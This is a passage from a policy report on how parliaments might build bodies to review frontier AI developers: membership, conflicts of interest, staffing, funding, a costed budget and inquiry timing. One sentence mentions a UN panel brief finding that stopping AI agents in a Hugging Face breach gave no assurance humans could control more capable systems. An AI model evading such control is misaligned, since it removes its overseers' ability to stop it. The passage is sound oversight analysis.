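The first argument against detachment is that it may reduce publicity, and much of a review body's influence comes from making it embarrassing to refuse what it asks. White warned that measured evidence sessions may get less media attention. Lord Norton, a Conservative peer and professor of politics, admitted to the House of Lords Liaison Committee that the Lords' committees were not good at publicising their work, and asked how many of them even had Twitter accounts. He also said that the committees covered policy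 patchily.

Unelected members also lack a mandate from voters, which matters more for some questions than others. Experts don't need a mandate to establish whether a developer's containment measures failed, but how much risk the public should accept in exchange for faster medical research is a political judgement. In its AI report, the Commons business committee wanted AISI to supply technical evidence and ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, according to the Society for Computers & Law. If a panel of experts set the limit on acceptable risk, ministers could reject it on the grounds that the panel was unelected.

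There is little evidence that detached bodies produce better reports. Russell told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that researchers had left the Lords' committees "almost entirely under-studied". Her own unit's in-depth study was of Commons committees. White's institute had not done a focused study of the Lords either. Her remarks drew on an archive of interviews with former ministers and on interviews for a study of mainly Commons committees, though many of those interviewees had also appeared before the Lords.

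Much of the other evidence comes from insiders. Norton and another peer, Lord Cormack, praised the quality of the chamber's inquiries on behalf of the Campaign for an Effective Second Chamber, a group they had founded that wants the Lords to remain unelected. Norton was candid about the weaknesses, and insiders know things that outsiders don't. But they were judging their own colleagues in a debate about whether those colleagues should keep their seats. None of these witnesses compared how often each chamber's findings turned out to be true or how many important subjects each had missed. The dates from 2017 are almost the only hard comparison, and they concern speed.

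The 2026 inquiries give some reason to think that elected members can be blunt too. The Commons business committee, on which the governing party's MPs have a majority, identified ten weaknesses in the government's safeguards, including the lack of any power to halt unsafe development and poor protection for whistleblowers. But this is only one report, and it appeared when public worry about AI was high, so MPs could please their voters and criticise ministers at the same time. A finding that was likely to cost them votes would be stronger evidence.

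A body can also include both MPs and peers, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights does. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after British banks were caught rigging interest rates in 2012, had a similar mix. White recalled that by the time it reported, the government's banking bill had reached the Lords, where the commission's peers could gather support for the amendments it wanted. A mixed membership looks like the best parliamentary option for a new AI body in Britain, with a chair from the Commons to give it some democratic authority and peers to keep it going through an election.

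Neither chamber has many members who understand how developers train AI models. Russell described the Lords as strong in law, science and the workings of government. In Australia, the shortage of such members led to a public quarrel. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote on 7 October 2026 that it was disappointing that the joint committee had not asked harder questions of Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Brookes (2026) reports in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that when Walsh gave evidence two weeks later, the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions himself.

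Duniam had a point, since academics who want better questions can submit them. But a committee with two or three members who knew the field would not have needed outsiders to supply questions. Requiring some members to have technical knowledge would help, although people with that knowledge in this field are more likely to have industry ties.

### The marked-up letter

Labor's Jo Briskey, who chairs Australia's joint committee, and Duniam, whom some reports call co-chair, signed the committee's October letter to the Prime Minister. The dispute is about the draft that an adviser in the Prime Minister's office had marked up. The news agency AAP had seen a copy.

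In the story that The Queenslander carried, Pocock complained that the adviser had vetted the recommendations in advance and that the chair had had no time to consider changes. It is not clear whose changes he meant. If he meant the adviser's, the notes probably did not alter the letter. If he meant changes that committee members wanted, the Prime Minister's office had been given a chance to comment and some members had not.

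Like Duniam, Briskey insisted on the committee's independence. Briskey said that members had reached consensus on the letter, though not all agreed with the overall approach, and that the aim was to get "above politics". This answer to Pocock was rather general, because it did not explain who had sent the draft to the adviser or why.

There are reasons to give them some benefit of the doubt. Duniam belongs to the opposition and had little to gain from letting a Labor prime minister's staff edit his recommendations. The letter was also somewhat uncomfortable for the government because it brought up the government's own data security. Someone may have shared the draft for an ordinary reason, such as checking that it did not conflict with the AI standards legislation ministers were already preparing.

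Even so, sharing the draft did damage, whether or not the wording changed. The government said its November measures were aligned with the committee's advice, which would normally be evidence that the committee had influenced ministers. But if an adviser had already read the recommendations and approved some of them, ministers may have been agreeing with a text that their own side had found acceptable. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, so the committee has lost its best evidence that it had an effect.

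Australia's parliamentary rules already restrict the disclosure of a committee's unpublished documents to outsiders without the committee's authorisation. It is not publicly known whether the members authorised disclosure in this case. The following rule would have prevented this doubt.

> Only the committee's members and staff may see a draft report, letter or other advice before members adopt it. Members may, however, vote to have a passage checked for factual errors or security risks. The committee's secretary then sends that passage, without any recommendations, to everyone it concerns on the same day. The committee publishes the comments it receives beside the final text, after removing anything that would endanger security.

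The words "without any recommendations" mean that an adviser sees only the factual passages and so cannot write "fine" beside a proposal. The rule covers letters explicitly because a committee in a hurry may not think of a letter as a report. It would also apply to developers, who could check a description of their containment measures without seeing the committee's planned recommendations.

A rule against showing draft recommendations to officials would remove one way for members to learn that a recommendation is unworkable. They can still learn this by putting the idea to officials at a public hearing, though that takes longer. The rule also cannot stop a member from passing on a draft privately, but it would make doing so a clear breach that a chair could not describe as normal consultation.

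The United States had a more serious dispute of this kind. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board began as part of the president's office, and in 2007 the White House made more than 200 changes to its first annual report to Congress. Lanny Davis, a board member, resigned in protest. Later that year, Congress made the board an independent agency whose members serve fixed terms.

### Two American boards in 2025

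The Cyber Safety Review Board is probably the closest precedent for an expert body on AI incidents, because it investigated technology companies and had no power over them. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021, and it started work the following year with 15 members. Some were officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and others came from companies including Google, Verizon and the security firm Palo Alto Networks. A homeland security official chaired it, and Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, was the deputy chair.

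Its best-known review covered a 2023 breach of Microsoft, in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read the email of senior American officials. The board reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published an inaccurate explanation of how the hackers might have got the key, and had corrected it months later, only after the board asked about it repeatedly.

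Google competes with Microsoft, so Adkins stood aside from the review. Dmitri Alperovitch, a security expert who then ran a think tank, acted as deputy chair. The review is good evidence that a body with members from industry can be severe on a large company, but weaker evidence that it can be severe on its members' own employers, because the board never had to judge one. A board drawn from a small industry will often judge its members' competitors, and those members may benefit from a harsh finding.

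The board's members depended on the homeland security secretary for their positions. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, citing a commitment to eliminate the misuse of resources. The board was then investigating the Salt Typhoon attacks, in which Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. The dismissals stopped the investigation before it produced a report and left the board with no members, though they did not formally abolish it.

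The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had much stronger protections. The Senate confirms its members for six-year terms, and no party can hold more than three of the five seats. In January 2025 the White House asked its three Democratic members to resign. They refused, and the president dismissed them on 27 January. That left one Republican member on a board that needs three for a quorum, so it could no longer open investigations or issue reports in its own name.

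Two of the dismissed members, the computer scientist Edward Felten and the lawyer Travis LeBlanc, sued. The law fixed their terms but did not specify the grounds on which a president could remove them. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, reasoning that Congress had designed the board to be independent and that letting a president remove members at will would defeat that purpose. The government appealed, and in July the appeals court put the ruling on hold. The board had no quorum during the litigation, and even a member who eventually wins such a lawsuit may have lost much of the term.

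The law founding an AI review body should therefore list the grounds for removing members, such as misconduct or incapacity, and name who decides. American courts may limit how far Congress can do this, but most parliaments have more freedom. Dividing the appointments among parliament, the national science academy and ministers would also help, because no single office could then remove every member at once. The law could also let the remaining members, however few, finish and publish any inquiry under way.

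Unfilled vacancies are a danger as well as dismissals. They also left the privacy board without a quorum from early 2017 until October 2018. A rule that members stay until their successors arrive would prevent much of this problem, but a hostile government could still cut a review body's budget.

The two boards also complicate the argument for detachment. Their members were unelected experts, so they had no voters to defend them when a new administration removed them. A president cannot dismiss a member of Congress, and a British minister cannot dismiss the chair of a Commons committee. A governing party can use its majority to replace committee members, but it has to do so openly, and those it removes remain in the legislature and can object there. Expert bodies seem easier to get rid of than parliamentary committees, at least where one office controls the appointments.

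### Members who know developers from the inside

Rules on independence from industry are harder to write, because the industry experience that creates a conflict of interest is often the reason for appointing someone. Academics are not always independent either, since many who study AI safety have taken grants from developers or used their computing power.

Some legislators also have ties to AI developers. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that when the Commons business committee questioned developers in October 2026, Anthropic's witness was Lord Booth-Smith, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He is a life peer and was chief of staff to Rishi Sunak when Sunak was prime minister. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, while still an MP, and said he would give the pay to charity.

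House of Lords rules allow peers to work for AI developers. Peers receive an attendance allowance but no salary, so the Lords expects many of them to have other work, which also gives them much of their expertise. A peer who works for a developer must declare it and may not take money to argue the company's case in the chamber. The whips would be very unlikely to put that peer on a committee investigating the company. A member who has no tie to a developer but hopes to form one is harder to identify, because a register of interests doesn't cover such hopes.

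The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts whom member states appointed from the Secretary-General's shortlist. When it published a preliminary report in July 2026, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected that the panel had not established its independence (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). The panel's report named its funders, which were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. But according to the researchers, it did not disclose how much the funders gave or on what conditions, and it included no declarations of members' interests.

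They said this was not evidence of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, but they objected that the public had to take the panel's independence on trust. They added that the panel relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, even though it had warned about developers assessing their own systems. They also thought its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, over the harms of existing systems, matched the research interests of its most prominent members. Because the panel had not published a method for choosing priorities, readers could not tell whether this emphasis reflected the evidence or its members' interests.

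The critics disclosed ties of their own. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the piece, had received a grant from the Omidyar Network. Readers can consider these ties when judging the criticism, much as the critics wanted for the panel.

The panel's later brief on the Hugging Face breach, published in September, is some evidence against the fear that the panel would be soft on industry. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's conclusion that stopping the agents this time gave no assurance that humans could keep control of more capable systems. Developers would not have welcomed that conclusion. The brief is not evidence against the complaint about priorities, however, because it is also about frontier risk.

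### Disclosure, recusal and cooling-off periods

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that outside overseers should be neither paid by the organisation they check nor answerable to it, even when they work inside its building. This strict test works well for current ties but less well for former employees, shareholders and people who may want a job later, so a review body needs further rules for them.

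Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Tucker and colleagues compare how three international scientific bodies do it. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a committee review declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to follow the medicines agency's approach, which also makes sense for a body that examines a handful of named companies. Some good candidates will decline because they don't want their finances online, but probably not many.

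A standard declaration-of-interests form would miss some ties to AI companies. Former employees told the Commons business committee about contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that discourage staff from raising concerns. A person who left a developer three years ago may still own its shares, or may have signed a promise not to criticise it. The form should ask about shares and options, confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements, research grants, free access to models or computing power, and any current job talks. Members should update it whenever their answers change.

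Disclosing a conflict lets readers know about it but doesn't remove it. Recusal, in which a member stands aside from a particular inquiry, does remove it, but the body loses that member's knowledge when it would be most useful. Recusal can also leave too few people to do the work. Suppose a panel has nine members and a quorum of five. Two members used to work for OpenAI, two have grants from Anthropic and one has a grant from Google DeepMind. If members stand aside only when the inquiry concerns a company they have ties to, seven can take part in an inquiry into OpenAI. If ties to a competitor also count, as they did for Adkins, only four remain and the panel cannot act. The same would happen in an inquiry into the whole industry.

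Members should not decide for themselves when a conflict of interest requires them to stand aside. Tucker and colleagues propose a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, which suits a panel of 40. A smaller body could ask an outsider, such as a retired judge, to decide, and then publish the decision. The rules should probably be stricter for shares than for former employment or research grants, because a shareholder can profit from a damaging report about a competitor.

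Cooling-off periods can apply before or after membership. A two-year gap between leaving a developer and joining the body gives loyalties time to fade, but the person's technical knowledge also becomes dated. Someone who left in 2024 would understand how the company makes decisions but know much less about its present models. A gap after membership is meant to keep the hope of a future job from influencing members' decisions. It is hardest on people in mid-career, who would have to spend two years away from the main employers in their field, and a panel that imposes it without compensation may end up with mostly retired members.

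Britain's experience with former ministers shows that cooling-off periods need enforcement. Until October 2025, an advisory committee reviewed the jobs that ministers took after leaving office and could set conditions such as a ban on lobbying. But it had no power to punish anyone who ignored them. An AI review body could write the restriction into each member's contract and pay part of the fee only when the period ends.

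| Rule | What it deals with | What it costs in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Public declaration of interests | Conflicts that readers do not know about | A few candidates who value their privacy |
| Recusal from particular inquiries | Ties to the company under examination | The best-informed members, for that inquiry |
| Gap before joining | Loyalty to a former employer | Knowledge of current models |
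| Gap after leaving | Hope of a job with a developer | Candidates in mid-career |
| Ban on anyone who has ever had ties | All past employment and funding | Most people who have trained a frontier model |

The last rule's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. A better arrangement would reserve votes on findings for members who have no current ties and have been out of the industry for two years. People with more recent experience would serve as non-voting advisers. They could explain how a developer stores its logs or suggest what to ask its staff, and they would make the same declarations as members. Because they would still have some influence over the findings, the body should publish their names and the inquiries they worked on.

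## Staffing and funding the body

Members of a review body usually have other jobs. An MP may give a select committee a day a week, and outside experts often give less, so the staff do most of the reading, checking and drafting. The number of staff limits how closely the body can examine anything, so whoever pays them can weaken the body by cutting staff, even if all the members remain.

### The staff an AI inquiry needs

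A Commons departmental committee usually has fewer than ten staff. Clerks run inquiries and advise on procedure, policy specialists write briefings and draft reports, and a few others handle travel, publishing and the press. This team is good at preparing MPs to question a minister. To examine a frontier AI developer, it would also need engineers, lawyers and people with security clearance.

The engineers' main job is to read test results. For example, a developer might report that its model failed at a dangerous task in all 50 attempts. A model that succeeds 5.8% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of failing 50 times in a row, so the result does not show that the danger is negligible. A policy specialist might report the zero without questioning it, but an engineer would know its limits and ask whether the model had the tools and the number of tries that a determined attacker would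 have.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, discuss proposals for licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. They note that few people are qualified to do this work, and many of them already work for the developers as staff or contractors. They also want evaluators to prove their skill in proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do. A review body could test job candidates in a similar way by giving them a test report with a few planted errors.

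Lawyers negotiate the terms on which a company hands over confidential papers and advise on what the body can safely publish. At least some staff need security clearance, because the most important evidence about a model's cyber or biological capabilities may be classified. Clearance can take months, so the body should start the process before it has an inquiry that needs it.

The body can borrow some of this expertise. British committees appoint outside experts as specialist advisers and pay them by the day for a particular inquiry. This works well for subjects that only some inquiries need, such as biosecurity. Parliament's science office, POST, writes short briefings for both Houses and takes doctoral students on placements. It can explain how developers test models, but it does not investigate companies.

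The US Congress has a larger pool of analysts. Its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), opened a science and technology office in 2019 and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. A committee with access to a team that size could borrow an engineer for a few weeks without hiring one.

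Borrowed staff, however, take what they learned with them when they leave. The staff who hold a company's confidential papers and keep track of its promises from year to year should be permanent. The body also needs enough in-house knowledge to direct contractors.

| Body | Year | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and Security Committee (UK) | From 2013 | 15.1 full-time posts | £1.84 million |
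| The same committee after cuts | 2024/25 | 9 full-time posts | £1.425 million |
| Office of Technology Assessment (US) | 1995 | Up to 143 permanent staff, about 190 people on a wider count | $22 million |
| GAO's science and technology office (US) | 2019 | 49 analysts | Part of GAO's $589 million |
| AISI (UK) | 2025/26 | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million |

The figure for GAO's whole budget comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The Commons pays its committees' staff centrally, so a departmental committee has no comparable budget. AISI costs far more than the others because it tests models itself. It had tested more than 30 by the time of the 2025/26 annual report from DSIT, the British science department. A review body that copied AISI's work would need many times as much money as any parliamentary committee, and would still depend on developers for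 access.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because many legislators thought they relied too much on the government's own experts. In that year's debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set policy for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and appointed its director. The chair alternated between the two chambers. Committee chairs requested most studies, sometimes on behalf of the minority's senior member. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board. The board could compel witnesses and documents by majority vote, but the law barred OTA from running laboratories. OTA's reports set out options and their likely effects without recommending any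 of them.

The budget of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. From 1985 Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, and contractors did much of the specialist work. At a 1979 hearing, a Senate subcommittee chairman raised allegations that many contracts had run late or over budget, and OTA replied that it had mostly changed the scope of the work as its studies developed. OTA produced around 50 publications a year, according to the American Institute of Physics' *On the Edge* (1995), but its full assessments could take 18 months or more.

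The most common complaint about OTA, from supporters as well as opponents, was probably that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. Other critics thought OTA was biased, especially over President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claimed in 1984 that at least one OTA division had cared more about discrediting the plan than about balance. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director had commended the study of the plan, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too. Rush Holt, later a Democratic congressman, said OTA's staff simply saw that the technology wouldn't work and reported it.

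In 1995, OTA's opponents most often argued that it duplicated the work of other agencies. Republicans had just won control of both chambers of Congress and wanted a smaller government. Senator Connie Mack complained that OTA gathered information that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could collect themselves (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, replied that no other agency could take on its work.

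Houghton proposed a compromise that would have cut OTA's budget to $15 million and moved it into the Congressional Research Service. AIP records that the House adopted his wording by 228 votes to 201, but then voted down the amendment containing it. Democrats nearly revolted over how the majority had handled the vote, and the chairman put the question again on 22 June, according to the House Congressional Record (1995). This time the plan passed, 220 to 204. On 20 July the Senate rejected a similar rescue by 54 to 45, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995), so it would have passed with five more senators in favour. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported that negotiators from the two chambers then dropped the House's plan as well. OTA's funding ran out in February 1996.

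Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office just by funding it. Several members have tried. In 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against Holt's attempt to restore a similar capability, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability*. In 2018 it voted 217 to 195 against another attempt, according to FedScoop's *Attempt to reinstate the congressional technology office falls flat in House*. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

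Supporters of reviving OTA argue that Congress gets plenty of advice from people with something to sell and has no good way to sort through it. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, made this point when the office closed. Closing it also saved little money, and *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (Harvard Ash Center, 2024) calls the saving "largely symbolic". Opponents can now point to GAO's technology office, which makes the argument that OTA would duplicate existing work stronger than it was in 1995. But GAO published only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, so before its expansion it was a limited replacement for OTA.

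OTA's staffing, a permanent core with contractors for specialist subjects, would suit a body that oversees AI developers. Its procedures would be a poor fit because OTA mostly waited for requests, took 18 months to complete a study and made no recommendations.

OTA's closure also suggests that a balanced board offers limited protection. Half its board members were Republicans, and some Republicans defended it, but critics complained that it mainly served the board and so had a narrow constituency. Legislators who had never used its work had little reason to defend it. A review body could reduce this risk at little cost by letting any member of parliament request a staff briefing, within a fixed number of hours each month.

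### The Intelligence and Security Committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies, including MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Its nine members come from both Houses of Parliament and see highly classified material. Its statutory basis and control over its own agenda give it much of what a designer would want in a mandate. But the Cabinet Office housed its staff and controlled its money, which was a problem because the committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office.

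In 2013 the UK government agreed that the office of the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, should move out of the Cabinet Office, with safeguards in the meantime. The move did not happen, and the committee says the safeguards were later "comprehensively dismantled". Its budget should have been £1.84 million for 15.1 posts, but by 2024/25 the Cabinet Office had cut it to £1.425 million and 9 posts. Meanwhile, the agencies were spending about £3 billion a year more than in 2014. These figures come from the committee's *Press Notice* (2025).

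The Intelligence and Security Committee asked for 15 extra staff for a limited period. The deputy prime minister agreed shortly before the 2024 election, but officials did not carry out the decision before Parliament dissolved. In May 2025, the committee's *Press Notice Covering the Work of the Committee* (2025) warned that it could not "keep its doors open" without more money. By December, the committee said that long-standing problems with its resources, governance and remit had at times prevented it from performing its statutory functions.

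This is the committee's own account, and it had an interest in making the shortage sound serious. The effects of the cuts are also hard to separate from those of the election, which left Britain without a committee from 30 May to 16 December 2024. In the 14 months before that gap, the committee held 23 full meetings and published two substantial reports, though it made only one visit to the agencies. But ministers eventually accepted the request for more staff, which suggests they thought the shortage was real.

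Recruitment was under way by December 2025. In April 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis confirmed that the committee would get the funding increase it had requested, according to the Cabinet Office's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). The committee's office was still in the department, and officials were working with the committee on where it should be based. A month later, the Cabinet Office recorded, another minister declined to say whether the new money covered legal advice independent of the government's lawyers.

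A British body for AI could easily repeat this mistake. The July 2026 reorganisation that brought AISI into the Cabinet Office also moved the government's AI strategy there, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Putting a new review body's staff in the same building would give them easy access to people with technical knowledge and to secure rooms, but they would then work for the department whose handling of AI they were supposed to examine. Parliament should employ them and provide its own secure rooms.

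### Who should pay

The simplest way to fund a review body is for parliament or a ministry to set its budget each year, which keeps the body accountable for its spending. This also lets opponents close the body by defunding it, without repealing its mandate, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

A multi-year funding settlement makes it easier to hire people who would otherwise worry that their jobs might disappear next year. DSIT's spending plans, for example, give AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total. But a later government can change these plans, and a flat sum buys less each year as prices and salaries rise.

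The body can be funded by a levy on developers. Kalkar and colleagues take as one model the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies. Those companies must by law pay its fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it. In Kalkar and colleagues' version for AI, developers would pay into a common fund on a sliding scale, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would help run the fund. Some of the money would go into a reserve for incidents and repeat tests, which no funder could veto.

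The company being reviewed usually pays for AI evaluation today. This can go wrong when the company also chooses the reviewer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't like one agency's rating could go to another. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority avoids part of this problem. It can order a financial firm to pay for a review by an outside expert, and can choose the expert itself.

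| Source of money | Example | Who can cut it off | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual vote | OTA | The legislature, every year | One hostile majority can end it |
| Multi-year settlement | AISI | A government that reopens its plans | The sum may fall behind costs |
| Industry levy | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | The legislature, by changing the law | Payers will lobby over the fees and what they buy |
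| Reviewed company | Credit ratings before 2008 | The company | The company can look for a lenient reviewer |

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA.

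*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), accepts the general form but would restrict what industry money can buy. Developers could pay for shared testing tools, but only neutral, non-industry money should pay for defining "safe" and "tested". The paper notes that public members hold a majority on FINRA's board, yet people still worry that those members' interests will change over time. It also proposes that each developer commit money and access to its models, including unreleased ones, in the same multi-year agreement, so that no developer can quietly withdraw either.

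Both proposals would stop developers from buying a favourable result. Nguyen and colleagues object to any industry money in the setting of standards, while Kalkar and colleagues mostly object to letting the payer pick the evaluator or influence the outcome, and think a compulsory fee can prevent that. The history of credit ratings supports their view, since letting banks choose their rating agency caused much of the damage. But a compulsory fee does not remove all influence. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, and the drug regulator negotiates review-speed targets with them whenever Congress renews the fees.

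A review body has more reason than an evaluator to avoid industry money, because it needs so little and its main product is public criticism. A company could dismiss that criticism more easily if it could show that a competitor had helped pay for it. Tying funding to access seems unwise here too. If a developer withdrew from such an agreement, everyone would notice, but the body would lose its evidence and part of its budget at the same time.

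A multi-year funding settlement from parliament is probably the best arrangement. If ministers want developers to bear the cost, they can tax the developers and pay the money into general revenue, without tying the body's budget to the receipts. The founding document could include the following clauses.

> Parliament employs the body's staff, and no department or company that the body examines may employ, manage or house them. Parliament sets the body's budget for five years at a time, and the budget rises each year with public-sector pay. It includes a fixed sum for each company that the body lists as a frontier AI developer. Any cut during the five years requires a separate vote, after the body has published its view of the effects.

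Clause 3 addresses what happened to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose budget shrank while the organisations it oversaw grew. The clause also gives the body a small incentive to list more companies than it should, which is another reason to make it publish an explanation for each listing. A determined majority could still override clause 4, but it would have to cut the budget openly.

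### A budget for four developers

The following budget is for a parliamentary body in London, in 2026 prices. It rests on assumptions, because nobody seems to have published how long a review body takes to examine a frontier developer. Each examination covers one company's safety policies, test results, security and handling of incidents, and includes one visit. The staff check tests that the company or AISI has already run, rather than running their own. The members are legislators, who receive no extra pay.

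Each employee works 200 days a year after holidays, illness and training. An examination takes 480 working days of staff time, including 190 from engineers: 120 on test results and logs, 30 on the visit, and 40 on interviews and drafting. The body carries out four examinations a year, which take 1,920 days. It also keeps 400 days for unexpected incidents and needs 480 to run itself. In total it needs 2,800 days, or 14 people.

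| Staff | Number | Days per developer | Other days per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 5 | 190 | 240 | £850,000 |
| Investigators | 3 | 120 | 120 | £270,000 |
| Lawyers | 2 | 60 | 160 | £220,000 |
| Clerks | 2 | 50 | 200 | £220,000 |
| Security and records officer | 1 | 30 | 80 | £80,000 |
| Operations and press officer | 1 | 30 | 80 | £60,000 |
| Total | 14 | 480 | 880 | £1,700,000 |

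The staff costs include pensions and payroll taxes. An engineer costs £170,000, a lawyer or clerk £110,000 and an investigator £90,000. The other costs come to £1.3 million:

- £200,000 for specialist advisers, at 50 days per developer and £1,000 a day
- £120,000 for four visits abroad by six people, at £5,000 each
- £400,000 for secure rooms and computers
- £280,000 for ordinary office space, recruitment, training and publishing
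- £300,000 in reserve

The body would therefore cost £3 million a year, a twentieth of AISI's planned budget, or £750,000 per developer. This is about £214,000 per employee, compared with £122,000 in the Intelligence and Security Committee's original budget. The difference is plausible because the committee's figure dates from 2013 and this team includes five engineers, but it also suggests that the estimate is not low.

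The 480 days is the least certain number. If an examination took 50% longer, the body would need 19 people and about £3.6 million. Engineers' pay matters about as much. Developers pay good engineers much more than £170,000, and raising the cost of each engineer to £300,000 would add £650,000 a year. With both changes, the body would still cost less than a tenth of AISI's budget.

### The same body with half the money

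With £1.5 million, the body could fully examine only one developer a year rather than two, because many of its costs would not fall by half. It would still need secure rooms and someone to look after the records, and it would struggle to hire a lawyer half-time. If it reduced spending on premises, computers and the reserve to £600,000, sent four people on each of two visits, and paid for 70 days of outside advice, it would have £790,000 left for staff, enough for seven people.

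| | £3 million | £1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 14 | 7 |
| Engineers | 5 | 2 |
| Investigators | 3 | 1 |
| Full examinations per year | 4 | 1 |
| Days kept for incidents | 400 | 200 |
| Days of specialist advice | 200 | 70 |

The two engineers have 400 days between them. Incidents and general work take 120, and the first full examination takes 190. That leaves 90 days for a second developer, 100 fewer than a full examination needs. The only investigator also has too few days left, and the clerk has none. In the remaining time, the body could read the second developer's published documents and make a short visit, but it could not check many of the developer's test results.

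With only two engineers, the body would also become fragile. If one left, it would lose half its technical capacity until it found a replacement, and nobody could check the remaining engineer's work. Each developer would face a full examination only once every four years. A company that had just had one could be fairly confident of not facing another for a while, unless the body chose its subjects unpredictably.

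The body could instead spread its staff over all four companies, giving each 210 days, including 70 from engineers. This would be enough to question executives and compare their answers with what their companies publish, but an ordinary select committee can already do that. Examining one company thoroughly each year and sending letters to the other three seems a better use of the money, because the body would hire engineers to check evidence that a committee has to take on trust.

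Sharing premises and services would help a review body keep more of its staff when its budget is cut. Houghton's plan for OTA would have cut the budget by 32% but only 50 of the 190 jobs (26%), partly because OTA would have moved into an existing agency. The Intelligence and Security Committee had a small separate office, and its budget fell 23% from the original level while its posts fell 40%. A review body with little money should use parliament's existing buildings, payroll and press office, and spend the savings on a third engineer.

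## Fitting inquiries to the speed of AI development

Even a well-staffed review body can report after ministers have made their decisions, or after developers have replaced the models it studied. The five inquiries below, by parliamentary committees in Britain and Australia, took between five weeks and 14 months to report.

| Inquiry | Opened | Reported | Time taken | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
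| Lords Communications and Digital Committee, on large language models | July 2023 | 2 February 2024 | 7 months | Spring 2024 |
| Australian Senate committee on adopting AI | 26 March 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months | 1 April 2026 |
| UK Joint Committee on Human Rights | July 2025 | 14 September 2026 | 14 months | Due 14 November 2026 |
| Australia's Joint Select Committee on AI | 20 August 2026 | Letter on 12 October, final report by 24 November | 53 days to the letter, about 3 months to the report | New measures on 10 November, before the final report |
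| Commons business committee | 13 October 2026 | 18 November 2026 | 36 days | Due about 18 January 2027 |

The Lords inquiry examined the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It took written evidence from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. It spent the autumn and winter on hearings and drafting.

The 36 days for the Commons committee's report are counted from the committee's first hearing, so they leave out its preparation. The committee had written to the AI minister on 16 September, and Narayan (2026) replied a week later, welcoming its plan to hold a hearing when Parliament returned. Counting from the committee's letter, the report took 63 days. Even that count leaves out some earlier work, because the footnotes to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cite a 14 April hearing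 from an older inquiry into AI and the workforce.

### Task length and the doubling sum

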